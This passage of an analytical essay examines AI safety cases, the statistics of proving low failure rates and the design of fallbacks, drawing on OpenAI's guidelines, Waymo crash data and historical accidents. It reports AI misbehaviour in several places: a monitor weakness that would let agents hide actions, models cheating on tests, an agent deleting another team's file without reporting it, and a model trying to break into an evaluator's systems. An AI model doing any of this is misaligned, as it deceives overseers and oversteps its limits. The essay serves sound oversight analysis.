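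OpenAI also wants several senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each case and each have a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders of a training run should answer for the case and for the response to any incident, with consequences in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

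By November, the company had turned part of this into a rule. Researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), an article on the company's system for halting such jobs. The rule covers more than the September guidelines, which concerned only reinforcement learning, because these jobs also include evaluations and data processing. An approved case still has to fit the job. If researchers can link many different experiments to one broad case, some experiments may break its assumptions without anybody noticing.

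OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a separate set of safety reviews, which a model needs to move from one stage of use to the next. The stages are research in sandboxes, practical work by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outside users. The evidence changes between stages. During research, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

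OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes refuse a release. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and took actions without asking users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. Skipping one version was a fairly small sacrifice, though, since the company planned to keep training the same base model. A safety case that blocked a whole generation of models would be a harder test of the company's willingness to refuse a release.

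### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn from the guidelines and the description of the stages what OpenAI thinks a safety case should contain and when its staff need one. To challenge a particular case, they would also need its claims, the evidence, the defeaters its authors considered and the names of those who approved it, which the guidelines don't provide. OpenAI has some good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how it contains a model would help anyone trying to get the model out.

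Visiting experts can partly make up for this. In July and August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. In three weeks, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That weakness would be a serious defeater in a safety case that relied on monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

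In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer visits by METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control
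- demanding tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

These look like the supporting claims of a safety case, and each could turn out false. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

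Some researchers think this access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters because talking to staff is one of the best ways to find a defeater missing from a safety case. An assessor who checks only the evidence supplied can confirm that the numbers are right and still miss a flaw such as the token that bypasses the filter.

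### Authors who look for confirmation

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. Leveson has long made this objection to safety cases, and the standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft.

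The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and wrote the scathing *Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who worked on the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the job as paperwork. They missed the most important dangers, and BAE handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser failed to catch this.

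Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They also criticise AI researchers who propose reviewing a risk case alongside each safety case, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. That seems a weak reason to reject reviewing both. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did something very similar with their counter-cases, which gave them a reason to look for what its authors had missed.

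OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and write dissents explaining why. It will work only if people feel free to write them. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed executives months before the summer's incidents to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives ignored them. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. In the public letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI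 said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if the remaining staff are even slightly afraid, the dissents will be milder than they should be, and readers of an approved case won't know.

AI-written documents make the problem worse. A language model can produce a coherent safety case in minutes, including plausible defeaters and answers to them, and the person who signs it may not understand it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a short statement of what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the case, predict what the system will do and say what would change their minds. The team designed tests for this but hasn't yet tried them on anyone.

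### Narrow claims and borrowed words

A safety case also covers only what its authors choose to claim. DeepMind's concerned scheming, so a model could satisfy it and still delete a customer's database by mistake. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks authors to account for the risks that remain, but Mowshowitz worries about relying on a list, and doubts that doing everything on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent model. He also wants OpenAI to count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would help because a blocked attempt can reveal a danger that the safety case left out.

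Supporters can reply that estimates and contingency plans are just as incomplete, and that a written claim at least lets readers see the gap. The coding company wrote "losses from deletion" in its case, so a reader can ask about corruption. But this only helps people who read the whole document. A customer who hears only that the agent has an approved safety case is likely to assume that the case covers everything.

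The term "safety case" may itself make people overconfident. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, warned that AI developers had borrowed terms from safety engineering without the practices behind them, which could give people a false sense of safety. One of her examples is treating alignment as safety. An aligned system does what people intend, which may itself be dangerous. If an operator tells an agent to clear out a storage volume, forgetting that it holds a live database, even a perfectly aligned agent may delete the database.

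Khlaaf also argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without defining the conditions it will work in. Developers of self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, which specifies conditions such as the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. The coding company can do the same by listing the databases, commands and credentials its agent may use. OpenAI can partly do it for a training run, which takes place on its own computers, although its agents have gone outside those limits before. Nobody can write such a list for a model that millions of people will use for whatever they like, so the claim that it is "safe enough" has to be either very narrow or very hard to support.

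In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Six weeks later, its researchers needed an "approved safety case" to run an agent. Outsiders can't tell how much closer its safety cases had come to the aviation standard by then.

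## Can the probability of an AI failure be known?

The coding company's safety case claims fewer than 0.01 permanent losses of customer records a year. Running the agent for a year without a loss would be only weak evidence for this claim. Even if the true rate were 0.5 losses a year, fifty times the limit, the chance of a year without a loss would be about 61% (e^(−0.5)).

### How much a clean record proves

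Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The true probability may be far below this limit, but a clean record of that length can't show it. After 20,000 tasks without a destructive command, the company could rule out rates above about 1 in 6,700, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000.

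In the safety case, the engineers found that, with a single backup, restores could fail no more than 1 time in 260. To show that by testing, they would need 3 × 260 = 780 successful restores in a row, which is more than two years of daily tests. If one restore failed, the multiplier would rise from 3 to about 4.7, and they would need about 1,230 tests. To support the limit of 0.01 losses a year from experience alone, they would have to run the agent for 300 years without a loss.

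In 2016 two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

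That is the easy version, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers have to wait for about

(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. As Kalra and Paddock point out, a safer car is harder to measure, because its failures come more slowly.

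The same formula applies to the coding agent. It issues about 26 destructive commands a year, so the company would need 96 ÷ 26 ≈ 3.7 years to know the rate to within 20%, or about seven months to know it to within 50%. Even seven months may be too long if the company changes the agent's model in the meantime.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

The formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Running that many hours would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years with ten thousand copies, provided nobody changed the software during that time.

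Two papers from 1993 examined whether software engineers could avoid the need for very long tests. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that they could not. They first considered reliability growth models, in which engineers record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. Engineers would have to extend it far beyond any failure they had seen, so the models don't remove the need for very long tests.

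A more promising idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let one version cover for another. Suppose two versions each fail about once in 32,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours:

1/32,000 × 1/32,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000,000

Testing each version for some 95,000 hours is practical, since ten computers could do it in about a year. But engineers also have to check that the versions fail independently, which means measuring how often both fail together. This takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

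Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and the software then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

So if the software has run for a year without failing, the assessor should give it an even chance of running for another year without failing. The chance of ten more years is 1 in 11. If an assessor is confident after a few thousand hours of testing that the software will fail only once in a billion hours, they must have been almost that confident before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a good development process and experience with similar products are also evidence, but thought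 that adding them would still fall far short of justifying such confidence.

Some flight software may well be that reliable, and neither paper implies that it can't be, but nobody can demonstrate it by testing. Aircraft regulators therefore set rules for how strictly developers must specify, review and test flight software, instead of asking for a measured failure rate. The rules are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm.

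### A rate that somebody has measured

If testing a system before release would take centuries, a developer can release it gradually and count its failures. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars would in more than 12 years. She expected widespread use to be the real test of safety, and worried that very strict standards might prevent that use.

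Waymo has since come close to the 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 92.1 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta, or 271.3 million in total. Waymo compares its crashes on its safety page with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The page gives percentages and differences, from which the approximate counts follow:

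| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, and with different luck it could have been one or eight. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes probably lies between 85% and 99%. That range is too wide to give a precise rate for Waymo, but luck can't explain the gap between 3 and 58.

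At the national rate, however, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

The method has been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and its human benchmark from police reports and state mileage data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places. Of the 11 crash types compared, collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest improvement. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 96% lower than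 the human benchmark for those with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for those in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types.

The benchmark matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the benchmark for reported injuries, since the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, which would still support the conclusion. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction.

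Quartz reported in July 2026 that some critics want more independent studies because Waymo or its partners supply most of the data. Outsiders can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage.

### What the crash rate leaves out

A failure rate covers only the failures that somebody decided to count. Waymo counts crashes in which another road user or object touches its car. Its data would include a crash in which a van runs into a Waymo car stopped in the road, but not an incident in which the stopped car blocks a fire engine, even though the delay could kill someone.

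The number of miles driven also provides little evidence about failures that affect the whole fleet at once. The 3/n formula assumes independent trials, which is reasonable when one car meets one careless cyclist. But every car runs the same software, so a city-wide event can stop hundreds of them together, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did. For that kind of failure, n is the number of blackouts, not miles, and a company that has been through two has almost no statistical evidence about how its cars will handle a third.

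The total also pools many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version has to drive

3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without one before its own record shows that it beats them. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and could do this within weeks, but those weeks come after the release. The company therefore relies on its safety case to decide whether a version is ready, and uses the crash record to check afterwards whether such decisions were sound.

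The figures cover surface streets in five places without much snow, and Waymo doesn't yet have enough motorway miles to report them separately. Within those limits, its results show that the failure rate of a complex AI system can be known. Measuring that rate took hundreds of millions of miles in real use, a legal duty to report crashes, and a century of practice at counting crashes by human drivers.

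### Why test scores for AI agents are not probabilities

No comparable record exists for AI agents. The closest thing to a failure rate is a score on a set of tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data.

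The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) take place in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. One scenario produced a failure close to what the coding company fears. An agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

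OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company can use differences this large to help choose a model, but it can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on 0.8% of the company's own tasks.

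An AI's overall failure rate depends on the mix of situations it meets. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%, though both test correctly. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be right 90.7% of the time, but a tester could only have found this by using the same proportions.

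An agent's cheating rate works the same way:

rate in use = sum of (share of each situation × cheating rate in that situation)

Suppose an agent cheats in 40% of tasks that it can't complete honestly, and in 0.1% of all others. If half the tasks in a test set are impossible to complete honestly, it will cheat in about 20% of them overall. If only 1 in 100 of a company's real tasks is impossible, it will cheat in about 0.5% of those. A test set with no impossible tasks would give 0.1%, a fifth of the real rate. Researchers who want to find bad behaviour have good reason to include many tasks that tempt an agent to cheat, but the resulting score doesn't predict how often it will cheat in use.

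Whether a model cheats clearly depends on its situation, and also on its instructions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes a hacking test that staff had set up wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model they were testing was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. A researcher behind CheatBench, a set of cheating tests from the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that telling an agent to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11% and Gray Swan's tests give it 4.1%, but both figures could be right.

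Repeating a scenario doesn't add as much information as the number of runs suggests. If an agent behaves well in one scenario five times, the testers have learned a lot about that scenario and little about the next. Even if somebody had drawn 25 scenarios at random from real work and an agent had behaved perfectly in all of them, the upper limit on the share of situations in which it cheats would be about 11%. (At such a small n, the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n.)

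Testers can also count only the cheating they notice. AISI used a language model to search its test records and calls its figures lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. The US standards agency NIST similarly presents its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. If a tool catches 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 8% implies a true rate of 10%. But researchers usually estimate the 80% from cheating they have already found, so that estimate also leaves out the cases that are hardest to find.

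Reports from real use show that failures happen, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users have described in public, including 622 destructive actions. The incidents are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. That many destructive actions would be alarming in a million tasks, but if there were ten billion tasks, the agents would be more careful than most people. The collection is useful for finding out what can go wrong, and a company could turn its examples into tests.

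For common failures, the coding company can make a better estimate than any public tracker. It can have engineers check a random sample of 3,000 tasks its agent has completed. If they find no cheating, the upper limit on the rate of cheating is 1 in 1,000 for this model doing this company's work. The sample has the right mix of tasks because it comes from real use. The estimate still depends on how well the engineers can recognise cheating, and the company would need a new sample after changing the model.

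### The record of estimates without failure data

When analysts can't wait for failures, they have to calculate or guess, and history has since tested some of their figures.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In his appendix to the official report on the accident, he wrote that their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

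NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. So few losses are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so the engineers' figure was reasonable. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

The managers could point to 24 successful flights before Challenger. By the 3/n rule, those flights ruled out only risks worse than about 1 in 8. The history of other rockets provided better evidence. Feynman described a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that very careful selection and inspection of parts might improve this to slightly better than 1 in 100. An estimate from similar machines, with an allowance for the differences, came close to the truth without any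 model of the shuttle.

Rasmussen's team calculated in 1975 that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American power reactors have now run for a total of about 5,000 reactor-years, with one major core melt, at Three Mile Island. The estimate implies an expected 0.25 melts over that period and a 22% chance of at least one, so the American record neither confirms nor refutes it.

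Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, over which the estimate implies one core melt. Leaving out smaller accidents, there have been five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three of the reactors at Fukushima. One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so the five melts were not independent. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and if the estimate is right, the chance of three or more is about 8%. Treating the five melts as independent would put the chance of five or more at about 0.4%, which would look very bad for the estimate.

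Neither calculation is a fair test of Rasmussen's team, who studied two American plants with designs very different from Chernobyl's. Still, the comparison suggests that a careful analysis can be right to within a factor of several, even for something that has hardly ever happened. It also suggests that such analyses go wrong when they consider one reactor at a time, because this leaves out events that affect several at once, such as a wave that floods three reactors.

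### Risk models that nobody can check

People who model catastrophic AI risks have even less evidence to work with than Rasmussen's team did. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what the field still lacks, describe a validation problem with no obvious solution. Modelers normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. But the AI catastrophes in question haven't happened, records of near misses are poor, and the models are meant to be useful before a catastrophe occurs.

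They also single out the assumption of independence, which most current models make and which they write is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has ten steps and experts give a future model a 50% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 1 time in 1,000. But if the experts are unsure only about whether the model will be generally capable enough, it will manage either all ten steps or none. With the same 50% estimates, the attack then succeeds 1 time in 2, which is about 500 times as often.

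Modelling the connections is possible but laborious. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Each connection needs its own estimate, often with no data behind it, so a more realistic model can produce a less certain result than a crude one. The procedures analysts use to collect expert opinions make the answers more consistent, but they can't provide the missing data on outcomes.

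The workshop's participants suggested some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the result depends heavily on a guessed figure. They can test individual parts of a model where data exist. They can also build several models on different assumptions and see where the results agree. Two models' estimates of the yearly damage from AI-enabled fraud might differ tenfold, but if both show that one safeguard prevents more of the damage than another, that is enough to choose between the safeguards.

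Someone who has to decide whether a risk is below a legal or ethical limit needs an upper bound on that risk. Jackson and colleagues note that a model covering only selected scenarios tends to give a lower bound instead, because it leaves out the harm from every scenario its builders didn't include.

### Which failures can be estimated

The coding company has examples of almost every case. After a year at 10,000 tasks a week, with the failure rates used so far, its own records could show the following:

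| Failure | What the company can observe in a year | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a destructive command | About 26 events in 520,000 tasks | The rate, to within about 40% |
| Filter misses a destructive command | Thousands of deliberate tests | The miss rate for the kinds of command in the tests |
| Restore fails | 365 daily tests | At most about 1 in 120, if every test succeeds |
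| Company permanently loses its records | One year of operation | At most three losses a year, if there are none |

The last row is useless on its own because the company already expects far fewer than three losses a year. The company can calculate a lower figure by multiplying the rates in the rows above, as it did to get 0.052, but the result is only as good as the assumption that those rates all hold at once in a real emergency. If that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, the table would not show it.

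People can estimate the probability of a failure well if it happens often or they can safely provoke it, provided that the conditions resemble real use and the system stays the same long enough for them to count failures. Ordinary car crashes meet these requirements, as does much everyday cheating by AI agents. For a rare accident with familiar parts, such as a lost database or a melted reactor core, people can make a rough estimate that may be several times too low or too high. The error may be larger if one cause can disable several safeguards.

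There is no stable rate to measure for failures such as an attacker finding the one command a filter misses, a fault reaching a whole fleet through an update, or a frontier model escaping its developers' control for the first time. Experts can still estimate a probability, which may help them compare dangers. But when one expert estimates 1 in 100 and another estimates 1 in 100,000, as NASA's engineers and managers did, no test run beforehand can settle which is right.

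## Do fallbacks work when they are needed?

A company can give its system a fallback without knowing how often the system fails. But fallbacks fail too, and a test on a quiet afternoon may reveal little about how one will perform in an emergency. The main designs respond to different triggers and rely on different things. For the coding agent they might look like this:

| Fallback | Trigger | What happens | What it relies on |
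|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a person | Agent is unsure, or the command is on a list | Agent waits for an answer | Somebody free to answer |
| Simpler controller | Monitor sees the agent approaching a limit | A fixed script takes over the job | A monitor that reacts in time |
| Safe stop | Agent can't continue | Agent halts | A state in which halting does no harm |
| Reduced permissions | Engineers find a fault in the agent | Agent can read data but not change it | Something other than the agent to enforce the limit |
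| Rollback | Damage has already happened | Company restores earlier data or an earlier model | A sound copy that the failure didn't reach |

An agent that abstains or asks a person when it is unsure needs a threshold for how unsure it must be. At 10,000 tasks a week, an agent that asks about 1% of them sends its operators 20 questions per working day. If it asks about 10%, they get 200 a day, or one every 2.4 minutes, and will probably start approving requests without reading them. The threshold also doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently. PocketOS's agent, for example, guessed that its deletion was harmless and didn't ask. It is safer to require approval for certain commands however confident the agent is.

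### A simpler controller takes over

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). This design doesn't depend on the AI noticing its own mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits the architecture to Sha (2001). Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

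The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the simple controller in a car does nothing but brake. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If the delay grows to 1.5 seconds because the computer is busy, the car needs 70 metres, and a monitor set to switch to the fallback at 50 metres will act too late even though the brakes work perfectly.

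Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. For the pendulum, they calculated the positions and speeds from which the simple controller could bring it back upright, and made the monitor switch to that controller before the pendulum left that range. Writing equations for everything a rover might meet is hard, so for the rover they set limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles. The fallback handled the neural network's faults in both machines, though these are much simpler than a car in traffic. The team warns that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. Both controllers ran in isolated sections of one chip. This protects the simple controller from a cyberattack on the neural network's software, but a power failure on the chip would stop both controllers.

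A simpler controller that takes over after an agent has sent a deletion command cannot prevent the deletion unless the hosting company delays it, as Railway now does.

### When stopping is dangerous

The coding company's approval screen is fail-closed, so if it breaks, nobody can delete anything. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions. An aircraft has to be fail-operational because it can't stop in mid-air. A training job can usually stop at any moment, which makes a central stop system like OpenAI's practical. The coding agent can't always stop safely. If it stops halfway through moving customer records, some may end up in neither place. Engineers can prevent this by putting the move in a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole.

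When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard that defines the term to set a minimum for what counts. If a car waiting for remote help just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over. Companies describe their robotaxis as level 4, which means the cars have to reach a safe state by themselves.

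For a robotaxi, pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

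Clearing the lane is sensible after many minor collisions, but this fallback relied on the car's software correctly identifying what it had hit, and the software had just got that wrong. Requiring the car to stay still after a collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging. It would also have required someone to always be available to check, and two years later Waymo ran short of people to do such checks.

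### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go. The assistant sends advice but doesn't take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

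The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Some reports mistook the 1,593 stops for the number of cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

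A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose the assistants on duty can answer four requests a minute. If three requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if five arrive, the backlog grows by one car every minute. After half an hour, 30 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 minutes. Cars stuck in traffic lanes also block other cars, which may then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures of the blackout. He suspects that the industry lacks good systems for prioritizing requests when there are too many.

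The county's transportation authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation (SFCTA, 2026). People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline should have been the backup when remote assistance failed, but Waymo told the hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. The mayor eventually phoned the company's chief executive.

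In its filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests, although some experts had first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, because waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car and became dangerous only when many cars did it at once.

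A rough estimate beforehand could have shown that the plan might fail. Waymo knew the size of its fleet, how often its cars asked for confirmation, and that it had about 70 assistants. For example, if the fleet reaches 20 dark traffic signals a minute and asks for help at one in four, the assistants get five requests a minute. This calculation estimates the number of requests during a blackout without requiring the probability of one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that blackouts were not rare because "California loses power all the time".

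Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can do without help. Even if none ended in a crash, they would rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 2,300 crossings. At that rate, 7,000 crossings in one day would result in about three crashes.

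The fixes are also specific to power cuts, and an alert that detects dark traffic lights isn't much use when the problem is a crowd. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars disrupted San Francisco's traffic again on 4 July 2026, during the city's fireworks.

### Restricting where the cars can drive

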